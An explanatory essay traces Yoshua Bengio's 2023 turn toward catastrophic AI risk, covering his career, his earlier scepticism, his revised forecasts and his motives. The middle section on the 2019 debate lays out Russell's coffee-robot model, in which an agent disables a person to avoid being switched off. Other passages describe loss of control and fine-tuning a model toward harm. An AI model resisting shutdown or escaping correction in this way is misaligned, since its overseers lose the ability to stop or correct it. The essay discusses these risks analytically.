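# Yoshua Bengio's 2023 turn toward catastrophic AI risk

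## Bengio's career and his view of AI danger before ChatGPT

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist, a professor at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind nearly all of today's artificial intelligence. For most of his career he thought that machines more capable than people were far in the future, and that any dangers they might bring were too. He changed his mind in the months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. During 2023 he signed two public warnings, wrote essays on how AI systems could escape human control, and testified before the US Senate. He worried about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm to a large share of humanity, which for Bengio includes the collapse of democracy and human rights as well as mass death. Its most extreme form is extinction risk, the chance that humanity dies out.

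Bengio's parents were Sephardic Jews from Casablanca who had emigrated to Paris, and the family moved to Montreal when he was 12, according to *He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* (The New York Times, 2019). Around 1985, as a student at McGill University, he began to read early papers on neural networks, some of them by Geoffrey Hinton. It was "love at first sight", he told Martin Ford in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews with people in the field. A neural network is a program built from many simple connected units. The computer adjusts the strength of the connections over many examples until the network gives the right answers. A network with many layers of units is called "deep". According to his own biography, Bengio earned a doctorate from McGill in 1991, spent a year at MIT and another at Bell Laboratories in the group of Larry Jackel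 and Yann LeCun, and joined the Université de Montréal in September 1993. The laboratory he founded there that year grew into Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

Neural networks went out of fashion in the late 1990s, and Bengio's group was one of the very few that kept working on them. During that period he built early language models, networks that represent each word as a list of numbers learned from text. Later, with Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho, he worked on attention, a mechanism that lets a translation network pick out the words of the original sentence that matter most for the next word it writes. Bengio noted in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, his August 2023 essay about his change of mind, that attention gave rise to the Transformer, the network design on which ChatGPT runs. So when he came to ask whether his research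 was doing harm, he was asking about work that had contributed fairly directly to ChatGPT.

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the closest thing computing has to a Nobel Prize, for work that made deep neural networks "a critical component of computing", according to ACM (2019), which gives the award. In 2022 Bengio was the most cited computer scientist in the world, according to GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks*. Few people could claim to understand the technology better, and most of those who could worked for companies that sold it. Bengio co-founded a software company, Element AI, but stayed at his university while Hinton worked for Google and LeCun for Facebook.

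Before 2023, journalists used Bengio's standing as an AI researcher to reassure people. When Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking voiced fears about superintelligent machines, Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) presented Bengio as one of the real experts who were not worried.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Psychologists distinguish system 1, the fast, intuitive thought people use to recognise a face or finish a familiar phrase, from system 2, the slow, deliberate reasoning they use to plan a journey or check a proof. Bengio used this distinction to judge how close such a network comes to thinking. He held that deep learning had mostly achieved system 1 but lacked system 2, and he spent much of the decade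 before 2022 trying to add it. In Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* he described his aim as solving the old problems of reasoning and planning with building blocks from deep learning.

Bengio also used that gap to judge how far off the danger was. As long as nobody knew how to build system 2, both human-level and superhuman AI seemed remote to him. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people on most cognitive tasks, and superhuman AI outperforms them on a vast array of tasks.

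An agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, rather than only answering questions. Misalignment is a mismatch between what people intend an AI system to do and what it pursues. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, gives the example of social media companies that built software to maximise clicks, a poor measure of what people wanted from a news feed. An instrumental goal is one that an agent adopts because it helps achieve another goal, such as avoiding shutdown in order to finish a task. If a capable agent has the wrong goal and a reason to avoid shutdown, the result could be loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop it. "Existential risk", a phrase that Bengio and his interviewers often use, covers both human extinction and the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

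### Statements from 2012 to 2018

In 2012 Bengio said a mouse's brain was infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, then added "ask me again in 10 years", according to *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (University Affairs, 2024). The remark was fairly typical of how he spoke in public over the following decade, when he was dismissive of AI's current abilities but left open what it might do in the far future.

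In early 2015, while Popular Science was presenting Bengio as one of those unworried about AI, he also signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. The letter called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely". In a blog post, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: Rise of the Machines"*, Korbonits (2015) noted that Bengio, Hinton and LeCun had all signed the letter, and found it neither alarmist nor reactionary. Signing it committed Bengio to very little, but it shows that the subject was not new to him in 2023.

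Bengio gave his fullest early statement a year later, when Will Knight interviewed him for MIT Technology Review (*Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight, 2016). Knight asked about runaway self-improvement, in which an AI system redesigns itself, becomes better at redesigning itself, and soon escapes human control. Bengio answered that nobody builds AI that way. He described machine learning as a painstaking process of acquiring information from millions of examples. A machine does improve itself, he said, but very slowly and only in specialised ways, and the algorithms in his lab were nothing like "little virus things that are self-programming". He said researchers fought to make their machines slightly less stupid, and that he used to think "artificial stupidity" would be a better name for the field.

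He also said that networks still needed people to label their training examples, whereas children and animals learn mostly without labels, and that machines did not understand language. His test for understanding was whether people could give a machine a paragraph, ask any question about it, and get the kind of reasonable answer a human would give. "We are still far from that," he said. Large language models would make that claim out of date within seven years.

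When Knight suggested that the long-run consequences still deserved thought, Bengio said "Absolutely". His more immediate worries were military misuse, advertising clever enough to manipulate people, and the loss of many jobs. He argued against the takeover scenario based on the methods of 2016 and said very little about what later methods might do. V_V (2016) posted the interview to LessWrong, a forum whose members had long argued about AI and extinction, under the title *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*. V_V concluded that Bengio had joined the public sceptics of imminent human-extinction-level AI. A commenter replied that Bengio had thoroughly addressed the word "imminent" but nothing else.

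David Krueger, a doctoral student in Bengio's lab, also replied in that thread. He wrote that he had talked with Bengio about the issue several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue" since the Popular Science article of the year before. Krueger wanted the field to move, so he may have been inclined to see a change, but he was also one of the few people in a position to know. Other forum comments also suggest that Bengio's view shifted. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a thread from 2017, one commenter remembered finding Bengio "pretty dismissive" at a conference three years earlier. Another credited Krueger, who ran AI safety meetups at Mila, with a significant part in getting Bengio interested. These accounts are hearsay, and Bengio's own suggests that Krueger had less influence on him. He told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI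 Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, that he had supervised Krueger's master's degree and knew how concerned Krueger was, but "didn't really pay too much attention to this".

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists and others together at Asilomar in California, where they produced 23 principles for the development of AI. Bengio signed the principles. In an interview published that month (Conn, 2017, *Yoshua Bengio Interview*), he agreed that he hadn't been thinking about AI safety quite as much before the conference, and said he had not really known the AI safety community. Russell's technical proposals had impressed him. He thought the speakers had spent too little time on misuse, since most of them talked about AI that fails to do what its makers meant, and fewer talked about people who use a working AI unethically.

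One of Bengio's reservations concerned the tenth principle, under which designers of highly autonomous systems should make sure the systems' goals "can be assured to align with human values". He found "assured" too strong. He argued that much of what people value is innate, so machine learning may not pick it up, and philosophy or introspection may not recover it either. Since complete alignment might be impossible, he proposed something like "we'll do our best". He already doubted in 2017 that anybody could guarantee the good behaviour of a highly autonomous machine, but he treated that doubt as a matter of wording.

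In July 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a large American funder of work on AI risk, recommended $2.4 million over four years for safety research at Mila, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators. In 2017 and 2018 he also helped to create the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, a statement of ethical principles. It grew out of talks with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities about the ethical and legal limits AI needed. He cared more about the Declaration than about the safety research. From 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and his public causes were discrimination by biased systems, autonomous weapons and concentrated power. In late 2018 he told MIT Technology Review that letting a handful of people or companies hold too much power is dangerous even in a democracy,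 in an interview excerpted by Slashdot as *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI, is Worried About Its Future*.

Bengio dismissed the danger most bluntly in 2018, after Asilomar and the grant. When Ford asked him about the warnings of Musk and Hawking, he said he was not concerned, because such scenarios were incompatible with the way people build AI. He said he had no idea whether things might be different in a few decades, but he called the scenarios "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He thought it was fine for some people to study the question. He also objected that the fear drew attention away from problems governments could act on at once, including killer robots, political advertising that exploits personal data, and biased training data. He had just signed a letter to KAIST, a Korean university that seemed to be heading into weapons research, and was pleased that the letter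 was working.

Bengio expressed similar views in a New York Times profile in March 2019. He wanted a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, but he called the "Terminator scenario" ridiculous because, he said, machines have no egos and no wish for freedom. He thought people who imagine a revolt are projecting their own psychology onto the machine. In an interview with Nature, which Common Dreams reported in *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019), he said that the dangers of people abusing AI "are very real".

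### The argument over the coffee robot, autumn 2019

Six months after the Times profile, two of his colleagues, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, made the no-egos argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, animals evolved a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no such instinct and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where a long argument followed in the comments. A forum user copied the exchange into *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. It is the best evidence of what Bengio thought before ChatGPT, because he wrote his comments at the time and was arguing with able opponents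 on both sides.

Russell objected that the danger requires no instinct. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions step by step and collects rewards, can show this. Suppose the agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the agent has a button that disables that person. If the chance of being switched off is one in a hundred, pressing the button raises the agent's success rate from 99% to 100%. As long as pressing it carries no penalty, it is the best policy however small the chance of being switched off, even for an agent without hatred, ambition or fear of death.

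Bengio's first contribution was to ask LeCun to respond to this. LeCun said the robot's interest in survival would end once it had delivered the coffee. He argued that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, and only someone incompetent would leave out a way to add new terms later. He also said that physics limits any machine, and that a second machine designed solely to stop the first would win because specialists beat generalists. People could build cars without brakes too, he said, but he saw no reason why they would. Zador disputed the word "optimal". He argued that killing people is risky for a robot that isn't omnipotent, since they may retaliate or build protector robots, and that an omnipotent robot would have endless other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied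 that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

Neither LeCun nor Zador found an error in Russell's simple model, but they denied that it resembled any machine a sensible person would build. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, and Russell asked why it had stopped, if not because the objective was wrong. This was a better example for Russell than the robot, because clever people at a real company had put a bad objective into a system that reached billions. LeCun thought it unremarkable that side effects emerge and people correct them, as they did with early jetliners that lost their wings. He saw little risk that anyone would accidentally build a system both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. He added that they were all arguing about the sex of angels, because no one had even the beginnings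 of a design for autonomous intelligent machines.

Bengio at first stayed neutral and summarised both sides, then gave his own view. He thought the central question was whether people could handle misalignment. He said it was "not clear we can for sure", but that it seemed reasonable to think they would manage in the future. He suggested that the disagreement was partly about tolerance for risk, since LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% probability of a fix and Russell would not if the remaining risk was existential.

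Bengio agreed with LeCun that engineers have far more control over a machine than society has over a person, because they can design and train its objective. He hoped that machines could learn values, which might hold up better than a list of hard rules. But he found it hard to deny completely that some future system could foil attempts to give it a harmless objective. LeCun answered that equally powerful AI could be used to police the objectives, a bit like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a design Bengio had helped to invent in which one network produces images and another judges them. Bengio replied that learned judges tend to be biased, and that a producer trained against a fixed judge fails by settling on a single kind of output. He preferred Russell's approach, in which the machine stays uncertain about what people want and avoids actions that might hurt them.

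He added two worries of his own. First, he asked how anyone could guarantee, even if misalignment were solved, that no single person would release a dangerous system out of stupidity or greed. That fear didn't depend on superintelligence. Second, he worried that the harm from a badly chosen objective, which was small and local while agents were weak, would grow as companies, governments and perhaps AI systems gained power. Cheating would get easier, and mistakes could threaten the whole of society without "much time and warning to react".

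The discussion already covers much of what Bengio would argue in 2023, including the unsolved alignment problem, the danger from a lone bad actor, the concentration of power and the prospect of little warning. He did not yet treat these concerns as urgent. He told another participant that such machines were "not for tomorrow", although it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues".

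### "Human Compatible" and the beliefs of 2022

Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues against building machines with fixed objectives, appeared that October. Bengio had read and evaluated it in preprint. In the August essay, he says the book made him more aware of a possible existential risk, but that he understood the argument about misalignment only intellectually and did not take in what it meant for himself or his career. He still believed that AI research was, on balance, on a good course. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had read the books and talked to people but "didn't take it seriously".

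Bengio's later recollections make him sound a little more naive about AI danger than the record shows. He told Lovely that five or ten years earlier he would perhaps have dismissed the danger because people would simply design smarter machines to be obedient, and that he began to see the difficulty when he read Russell's book. But at Asilomar, two years before the book came out, he already doubted that complete alignment was possible.

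Bengio's last substantial statement before ChatGPT is *Could AI one day be smarter than the human brain?*, an article CTV News published on 1 February 2022. In *Superintelligence*, a longer version on his website, he attacks a newspaper story's claim that machines would be a billion times smarter than the brain by mid-century. Together with the August essay, it shows fairly exactly what he believed in 2022.

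Bengio was confident that people could build AI smarter than themselves. He reasoned that brains are machines, and that an artificial one could have more memory, more data and fewer biases. He was less sure that AI could be "wildly" smarter, because many computational problems become exponentially harder as they grow, and nobody knows where the limits of intelligence lie. His change of view in 2023 was not about whether superhuman AI was possible, since he had believed that all along.

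Bengio's view of the timing did change. In public he had refused to name a date. In 2018 he would say only that human-level AI would not come in the next few years, and in 2022 he said that forecasts had no scientific basis and that one expert's opinion could not settle so hard a question. Privately he had expected it to take "decades to centuries", according to the August essay, and he agreed when Lovely described his expectation as 20 to 100 years. The two ranges don't quite match, and both were given in hindsight, but either one puts the danger further off than people ordinarily plan for.

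Bengio believed that AI would do more good than harm with some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and that society would gain large benefits well before any machine became dangerous. He lost that confidence in 2023, and his concern about misuse grew. The 2022 article already calls for governments to regulate AI immediately, because nobody can say how fast it will advance.

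Bengio's position on safety research was more mixed than the word "premature" suggests. He had signed a letter that called it timely, accepted a grant for it, and told LeCun that it was not too early to start. But he shared the common view that human-level AI would probably look quite different from current systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms in advance. He was glad that some people worked on the problem but was content to continue his own work on system 2, aaposition he later reversed.

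Bengio also took it for granted that scientists should publish what they find. By his own account, it had never occurred to him that some knowledge might be dangerous or that some code should not be made generally available.

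## Why ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his mind, November 2022 to August 2023

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found odd prompts that made it incoherent, which suggested to him that it was still far from deliberate (system 2) reasoning. Over the next month or two, he grew steadily more impressed. In the August essay, he wrote that the best systems had mostly mastered language and were "essentially passing the Turing test", which a machine passes if people conversing with it cannot tell it is a machine. ChatGPT still made things up and contradicted itself, but it usually produced at least "the appearance of reasoning".

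On the podcast ACM ByteCast (2024), Bengio explained why this surprised him. Researchers already knew that language models improve along a remarkably straight line. If a laboratory doubles the computing power and the data, it can calculate in advance how much better the model will predict the next word. Bengio knew this, but he had not foreseen that better next-word prediction would at some point produce a machine people could talk to. He had expected that to take at least ten years, perhaps several decades. He said Hinton was surprised too, although Hinton worked at Google, which was developing similar models. Bengio thought nobody understood how the measured accuracy related to the abilities people noticed, so the trend gave him little help in guessing which ability would come next.

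GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and he thought it had clearly progressed on system 2. He also thought it likely that OpenAI had changed nothing fundamental in the design and had only used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. This was an informed guess, since OpenAI had kept the design secret. If he was right, GPT-4 weakened the argument in his own papers that system 2 needed ingredients language models lacked, because some of the gap seemed to be closing without them.

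He was also struck by how general the new models were. Researchers used to train a system for one task, and later for five or ten, he told Garrison Lovely of Obsolete. Now a large language model could often play a new game without retraining after a person explained the rules and showed it a few examples. Bengio called this a "regime change" and thought it made the models dangerous as well as useful, because a malicious person could describe a harmful goal just as easily. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, could turn a harmless model into a harmful one at almost no cost. Hobbyists had already used the program Auto-GPT to turn chatbots into crude agents. Shortly before signing the pause letter in late March, Bengio called AI potentially "as destructive as nuclear bombs", according to The Logic.

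### The research in his own laboratory

Unlike most people who were impressed by ChatGPT, Bengio had a particular reason to think that the rest of the problem was nearly solved. He had worked for more than two years on a new way to train large networks that might give them system 2 reasoning. He says in the August essay that this work and what he had seen of the chatbots made him realise that his old estimates needed to change radically.

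In the spring of 2023, Bengio and Edward Hu, one of his doctoral students, described the approach in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*. They divided reasoning into a world model, which holds knowledge, and an inference machine, which uses that knowledge to answer questions. For the board game Go, a good world model is small because the rules fit on a page, but the inference machine must be a very large network to play at a champion's level. Current language models use a single network for both jobs. Bengio and Hu thought that such a network could easily end up with an overcomplicated picture of the world, which might explain why it sometimes fails in new situations where people would cope.

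Their remedy was to separate the world model from the inference machine. The world model would be compact and would represent cause and effect as well as its own uncertainty. The inference machine could be as large as anyone liked, because it would be trained on questions put to the world model, and only computing power limits the supply of such questions. To train it, the laboratory had developed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to propose many different good answers instead of a single best one. They build each answer in small steps, as one might assemble a molecule atom by atom, and researchers had already applied them to drug discovery.

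This gave Bengio information that outsiders lacked. If scaling had more or less achieved system 1, and he could name a plausible method for system 2, then one successful research programme might close the remaining gap. But scientists tend to overrate their own methods, and a method that works on molecules may be years from working on general reasoning.

The post is also in some tension with Bengio's later account. He and Hu wrote that further scaling was "unlikely to resolve these reliability issues". They cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse, many of which involve reasoning. But in June 2023 Bengio published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a set of sceptical questions with his replies. He argued there that models had become so competent "simply because of scale" that minor changes to the algorithms might fill the rest of the gap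 within a few years. The two positions are compatible if most of the progress comes from scale and the rest from a modest new idea. Still, in the spring he had presented the missing part as a long-term research direction, and by June he thought it might require only minor changes.

He did not think his concern depended on settling this. An imaginary sceptic in the FAQ objected that researchers often reach the top of one mountain only to find another behind it. "Very true," Bengio replied, but he said his worry didn't assume that scaling and engineering would be enough. There might or might not be a major obstacle that nobody had seen. Companies were spending billions of dollars to find out, and he asked what would happen if the open research questions "pan out in the next few years".

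The new forecast also changed how he saw Russell's argument about misalignment, which he had known since 2019. Nobody knew how to make a machine smarter than people safe, and one might now arrive in five years. He told Lovely it was "like, one plus one equals two". He read more about AI safety that winter and spring, and concluded that researchers, himself included, were racing to build systems they did not know how to control.

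### His forecasts side by side

Bengio repeated his forecast many times in 2023, with small differences. Besides the FAQ and the August essay, he gave versions of it in interviews with The New Yorker Radio Hour and Global News (Mannie, 2023), in written testimony to the US Senate (Bengio, 2023), and to TIME, which spoke to him in late August for a profile.

| Source | What he had expected before | What he expected in 2023 |
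|---|---|---|
| The New Yorker Radio Hour | ChatGPT's level in 10 to 20 years, human level in about 50 | Smarter than humans in perhaps "as few as five years" |
| Bengio, FAQ, June | 20 to 100 years | Superhuman intelligence in 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence |
| Mannie, June | Not given | Human-level AI in a few years to a few decades |
| Bengio, Senate testimony, July | "Decades or even centuries" | Human-level AI within two decades, possibly within a few years |
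| Bengio, August essay | "Decades to centuries" | Human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |
| TIME, late August | Not given | AI that outperforms humans at all tasks in 5 to 20 years |

Bengio's earlier figures are looser because he attached no confidence level to them. Still, 50 years is close to the geometric midpoint of 20 to 100 years (about 45), though "centuries" extends well beyond that range. The geometric midpoint of 5 to 20 years is 10, so his central expectation fell to less than a quarter of what it had been. The two ranges meet at 20 years, which means the earliest date he had once thought likely became roughly the latest.

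His forecasts also differed in what they predicted, which was superhuman intelligence in the FAQ and human-level AI in the August essay. He treated the two as nearly the same event because computers can copy and share what they learn far faster than people can, so a machine that matched people would soon surpass them.

Counted from the summer of 2023, 5 to 20 years means 2028 to 2043. His 95% confidence in June left a 5% chance for every other date, including never. If he split that evenly between the two ends of the range, he gave a 2.5% chance to arrival before the middle of 2028. By August his confidence was 90%, which doubled the chance that his range was wrong to 10%, and the chance of arrival before the middle of 2028 to 5%. Perhaps he didn't mean much by the change, since people rarely choose between 90% and 95% with great care.

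Bengio gave human-level AI only a small chance of arriving within five years, but he repeatedly raised that possibility in public. He told the Senate that it could come "possibly within the next few years", and he wrote in comments to the US National AI Advisory Committee that loss of control might come "in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty". These hedged statements are consistent with his estimates, but a listener who didn't know the estimates would probably have taken five years for a fairly likely date, when he had put it at the edge of his range.

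IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he told the Senate hearing a shorter timeframe of, say, five years "is really worrisome", because people would need more time than that to reduce the threats. Laws and treaties take years, and in his interview with Mannie he added that societies might have to rethink their economic and political systems. Governments would lose little by preparing for 2028 even if the machines came in 2040, but if they prepared too late, there might be no second attempt. This argument holds even if the probability of early arrival is small, provided the harm would be large enough. Years later, in remarks reported by The Independent, he made the same argument with a shorter timeframe, speaking of urgency "in case it's just three years".

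Bengio and LeCun disagreed mostly about what would happen when such machines arrived, not about how soon they would arrive. In a statement for Senator Chuck Schumer later in 2023, Bengio put the forecasts of all three Turing Award winners, including LeCun's, in a range from "a few years to a few decades".

### Whether one surprise justifies so large a revision

Bengio's new estimate of 5 to 20 years until human-level AI rested on more than his surprise at ChatGPT and GPT-4. By the figures he gave The New Yorker Radio Hour, they arrived 10 to 20 years earlier than he had expected. Moving his whole schedule forward by that much would put human-level AI 30 to 40 years away instead of 50. To reach his new range, he also had to believe that progress had sped up or that the remaining gap was smaller than he had thought, and he believed both. He based the first belief on the money pouring into the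 field after ChatGPT, and the second largely on his own research and on GPT-4. These grounds are reasonable but much less certain than the fact that ChatGPT worked.

A sceptic might also say that Bengio was impressed by fluency, which is weak evidence of understanding in a machine. A person who writes clearly about a subject usually understands it, but a machine built to continue text may produce the form of an argument without being able to follow one. The Turing test is poor protection against this mistake because it measures whether people are convinced. Bengio acknowledged on ACM ByteCast that months of use had shown where the models were weak, but noted that it "took a lot of work to figure that out". The sceptic can reply that the weaknesses were hard to find because the models were fluent.

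Before GPT-4 appeared, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of deep learning, granted in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that large language models had some room left to improve, but he doubted that this would be enough. He had offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that artificial general intelligence would not exist by 2029, and Musk did not reply. Bengio had once held a similar view about scale. In a commentary headed *Yoshua Bengio*, he asked whether AI needed only bigger hardware and more data, and answered, "I believe we're missing something".

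People have misread a single impressive machine before. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recalls the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt built in the 1950s. The New York Times expected its descendants to walk, talk, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious. By 1971 the field had largely abandoned the approach for hand-written rules. The perceptron is an odd precedent for a sceptic to cite, though, because today's language models descend from it, which suggests the enthusiasts had the right method but were half a century too early.

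Bengio's comparison of ChatGPT with GPT-4 is his best answer to the objection that the models were merely fluent. If they had only been learning to sound right, a bigger model should have sounded better without reasoning better, but he saw the reasoning improve. His August essay gives no test scores or examples to support this, so readers had to trust the judgement he had formed that spring. Progress over the following three years has supported it.

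Bengio was right to revise his views, but some of what looked to him like a sudden acceleration was a trend that a few outsiders had already noticed. In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor. Most researchers shrugged, according to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, and one common verdict was that the paper was disappointing. Gwern had concluded that same year that making models larger would, by itself, improve them a great deal, and two years later, still before ChatGPT, judged that the idea had held up.

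The early end of his forecast holds up better against these objections than the late end. Someone who has just been wrong by decades has good reason to take earlier dates seriously and to trust his own precision less. Bengio's new range was proportionally about as narrow as the old one, and at 95% confidence it left perhaps one chance in forty that superhuman AI would take longer than 20 years. Nothing he had seen in ChatGPT could rule out a hidden obstacle that firmly, and in the FAQ he admitted there might be one. The vaguer "few decades" he gave Mannie was easier to defend, and his case for preparing early did not depend on the upper limit.

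### Whether he felt "lost"

On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran the headline "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work". Bengio opened his August essay by objecting that this was "a statement I never made, not to the BBC nor to any other media".

Bengio's denial is hard to reconcile with his reported words. On the same day as the BBC page, *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023), an article for Fortune, quoted him as telling the BBC, "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". The sentence just before this describes how emotionally challenging the situation is for people inside the field. Bengio quoted that sentence himself in August, in a longer version about people who have built a career and an identity around bringing something useful to humanity, but he didn't mention the one that follows. He may have been denying only the headline's claim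 that he was lost *over his life's work*, or the quotation may be inaccurate.

The stronger version spread quickly. In June, DeepLearning.AI's *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* said he was questioning the value of his life's work, and an interviewer for VentureBeat described him as "somewhat regretful" of it.

Even if the BBC got the word wrong, it was close to right about his mood. Bengio explained in August that he had been changing his mind about whether his work, a race to close the gap between current AI and human intelligence, was in line with his values. He described the feeling to TIME more harshly than the BBC had, saying it was as if you thought you had acted well all your life and somebody told you that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". His first reaction to ChatGPT had been "visceral", according to the profile, and he needed all winter and much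 of the spring to adjust. He told Goldman, in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026), that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem.

Most of Bengio's August essay explains why researchers find it hard to think clearly about AI risk. He argues that people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and that this gives them the energy to continue. The thought that their work might be very destructive is painful, so they dismiss it or look for a reassuring argument. He had done this himself, "somehow looking the other way". He told The New Yorker Radio Hour that it is more comfortable to believe your field is good for humanity. By 2026 he was using the textbook term for this, "motivated cognition", and applying it to the leaders of AI companies as well.

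Bengio wrote that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his thinking, including his new opinions, and that people with strong positions on either side should examine the emotions behind their certainty. He compared the disagreement over AI risk to a familiar problem in machine learning, in which two models fit the same data equally well but disagree sharply about cases the data do not cover. The sensible response is to give weight to every model that agrees with the facts. In his view, this ruled out both being certain of doom and ridiculing other people's fears as science fiction, a label he had used himself in 2018.

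He also borrowed a story about the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio used the story to argue that caution means different things for a scientist, who should avoid claims he can't support, and for someone who has to decide what to do. By that standard, he could recommend action based on a forecast he would never have put in a scientific paper.

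### Other explanations of the change

If bias kept Bengio calm before 2023, it might also have alarmed him afterwards, and his grandson seems the most likely source. The boy was 20 months old in August 2023, and Bengio wrote that he could not ignore the empathy he felt for him and for everyone else whose lives might be at stake. His family is more prominent in his recent accounts. *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably* (Pomeroy and Whiting, 2026), based on an interview for the World Economic Forum, describes a moment that was more emotional than intellectual, when he looked at a one-year-old and wondered whether the boy would have a life at 21 and whether he would live in a democracy. Bengio told Goldman that his view of his research had "exploded in my face" when he thought about his children's future.

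The timing suggests that emotion did not come first. Bengio's grandson was born around the end of 2021, and a few weeks later, in February 2022, Bengio published his article on whether AI could outsmart the brain and showed no alarm. The change in the following year was ChatGPT. His first written explanation, the April 2023 post *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, rests on "unexpected acceleration". In the extract that his institute, Mila, published as *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he says he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year earlier. Emotion better explains why he acted than why he changed his forecast. He had accepted Russell's argument in 2019 and done almost nothing about it. Once he put the danger 5 to 20 years away, within his grandson's youth, he could no longer treat it as an abstract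 problem.

A subtler emotional explanation is that the chat interface itself affected him. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said that earlier AI had been largely invisible and that a system people could interact with had "a really visceral effect" on the public, in remarks reproduced in the institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023). She was not talking about Bengio, but TIME also used the word "visceral" for his reaction. GPT-3 had been available for more than two years without provoking that reaction in him, so the experience of conversation probably played some part. But he was better placed than most people to judge the system behind the interface, and he began by trying to break it.

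The evidence for status as a motive is thin. David Remnick, who hosts The New Yorker Radio Hour, asked whether the warnings might sound like an old guard complaining about a new generation of scientists. Bengio said no, because his students and other young people were worried too. His answer shows that the concern was not confined to older scientists, but it doesn't settle what an eminent scientist gains by voicing it. Kyunghyun Cho, Bengio's former collaborator on attention, complained to VentureBeat about a "hero scientist" narrative, and suspected that it was why organisers of public letters always put Hinton and Bengio at the top. He was criticising how other people used the two men, for whom he professed "immense respect". Cho added that any forecast of AI risk involves subjective choices about what is likely and how bad it would be. Bengio already had about as much standing as a computer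 scientist can have, and he risked some of it by telling colleagues that their shared life's work might be dangerous. He told Maclean's (2024) that the hardest part psychologically was unproductive debate with colleagues who were his friends.

Safety researchers had more opportunity to influence him. He had known David Krueger for about a decade and thanked him in the acknowledgements of the August essay. Open Philanthropy had paid for safety research in his group, and the Future of Life Institute had invited him to Asilomar. Cho said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donors' money, was "driving the whole thing" around existential risk. VentureBeat noted that the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, got more than 90% of its money from Open Philanthropy. The ties have since become closer. According to Goldman, LawZero, the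 non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build safer AI, has support from Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), the Future of Life Institute and the Gates Foundation.

But Bengio's ties to safety researchers came years before the change, and his dismissive remarks in 2018 suggest that they had little effect for a long time. The researchers had given him an argument, but it did not persuade him until his forecast changed. He cites Hinton most on the forecast, and Hinton was hardly part of the safety community. Bengio told TIME that the two had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". However, they had shared a field and a set of assumptions for over thirty years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

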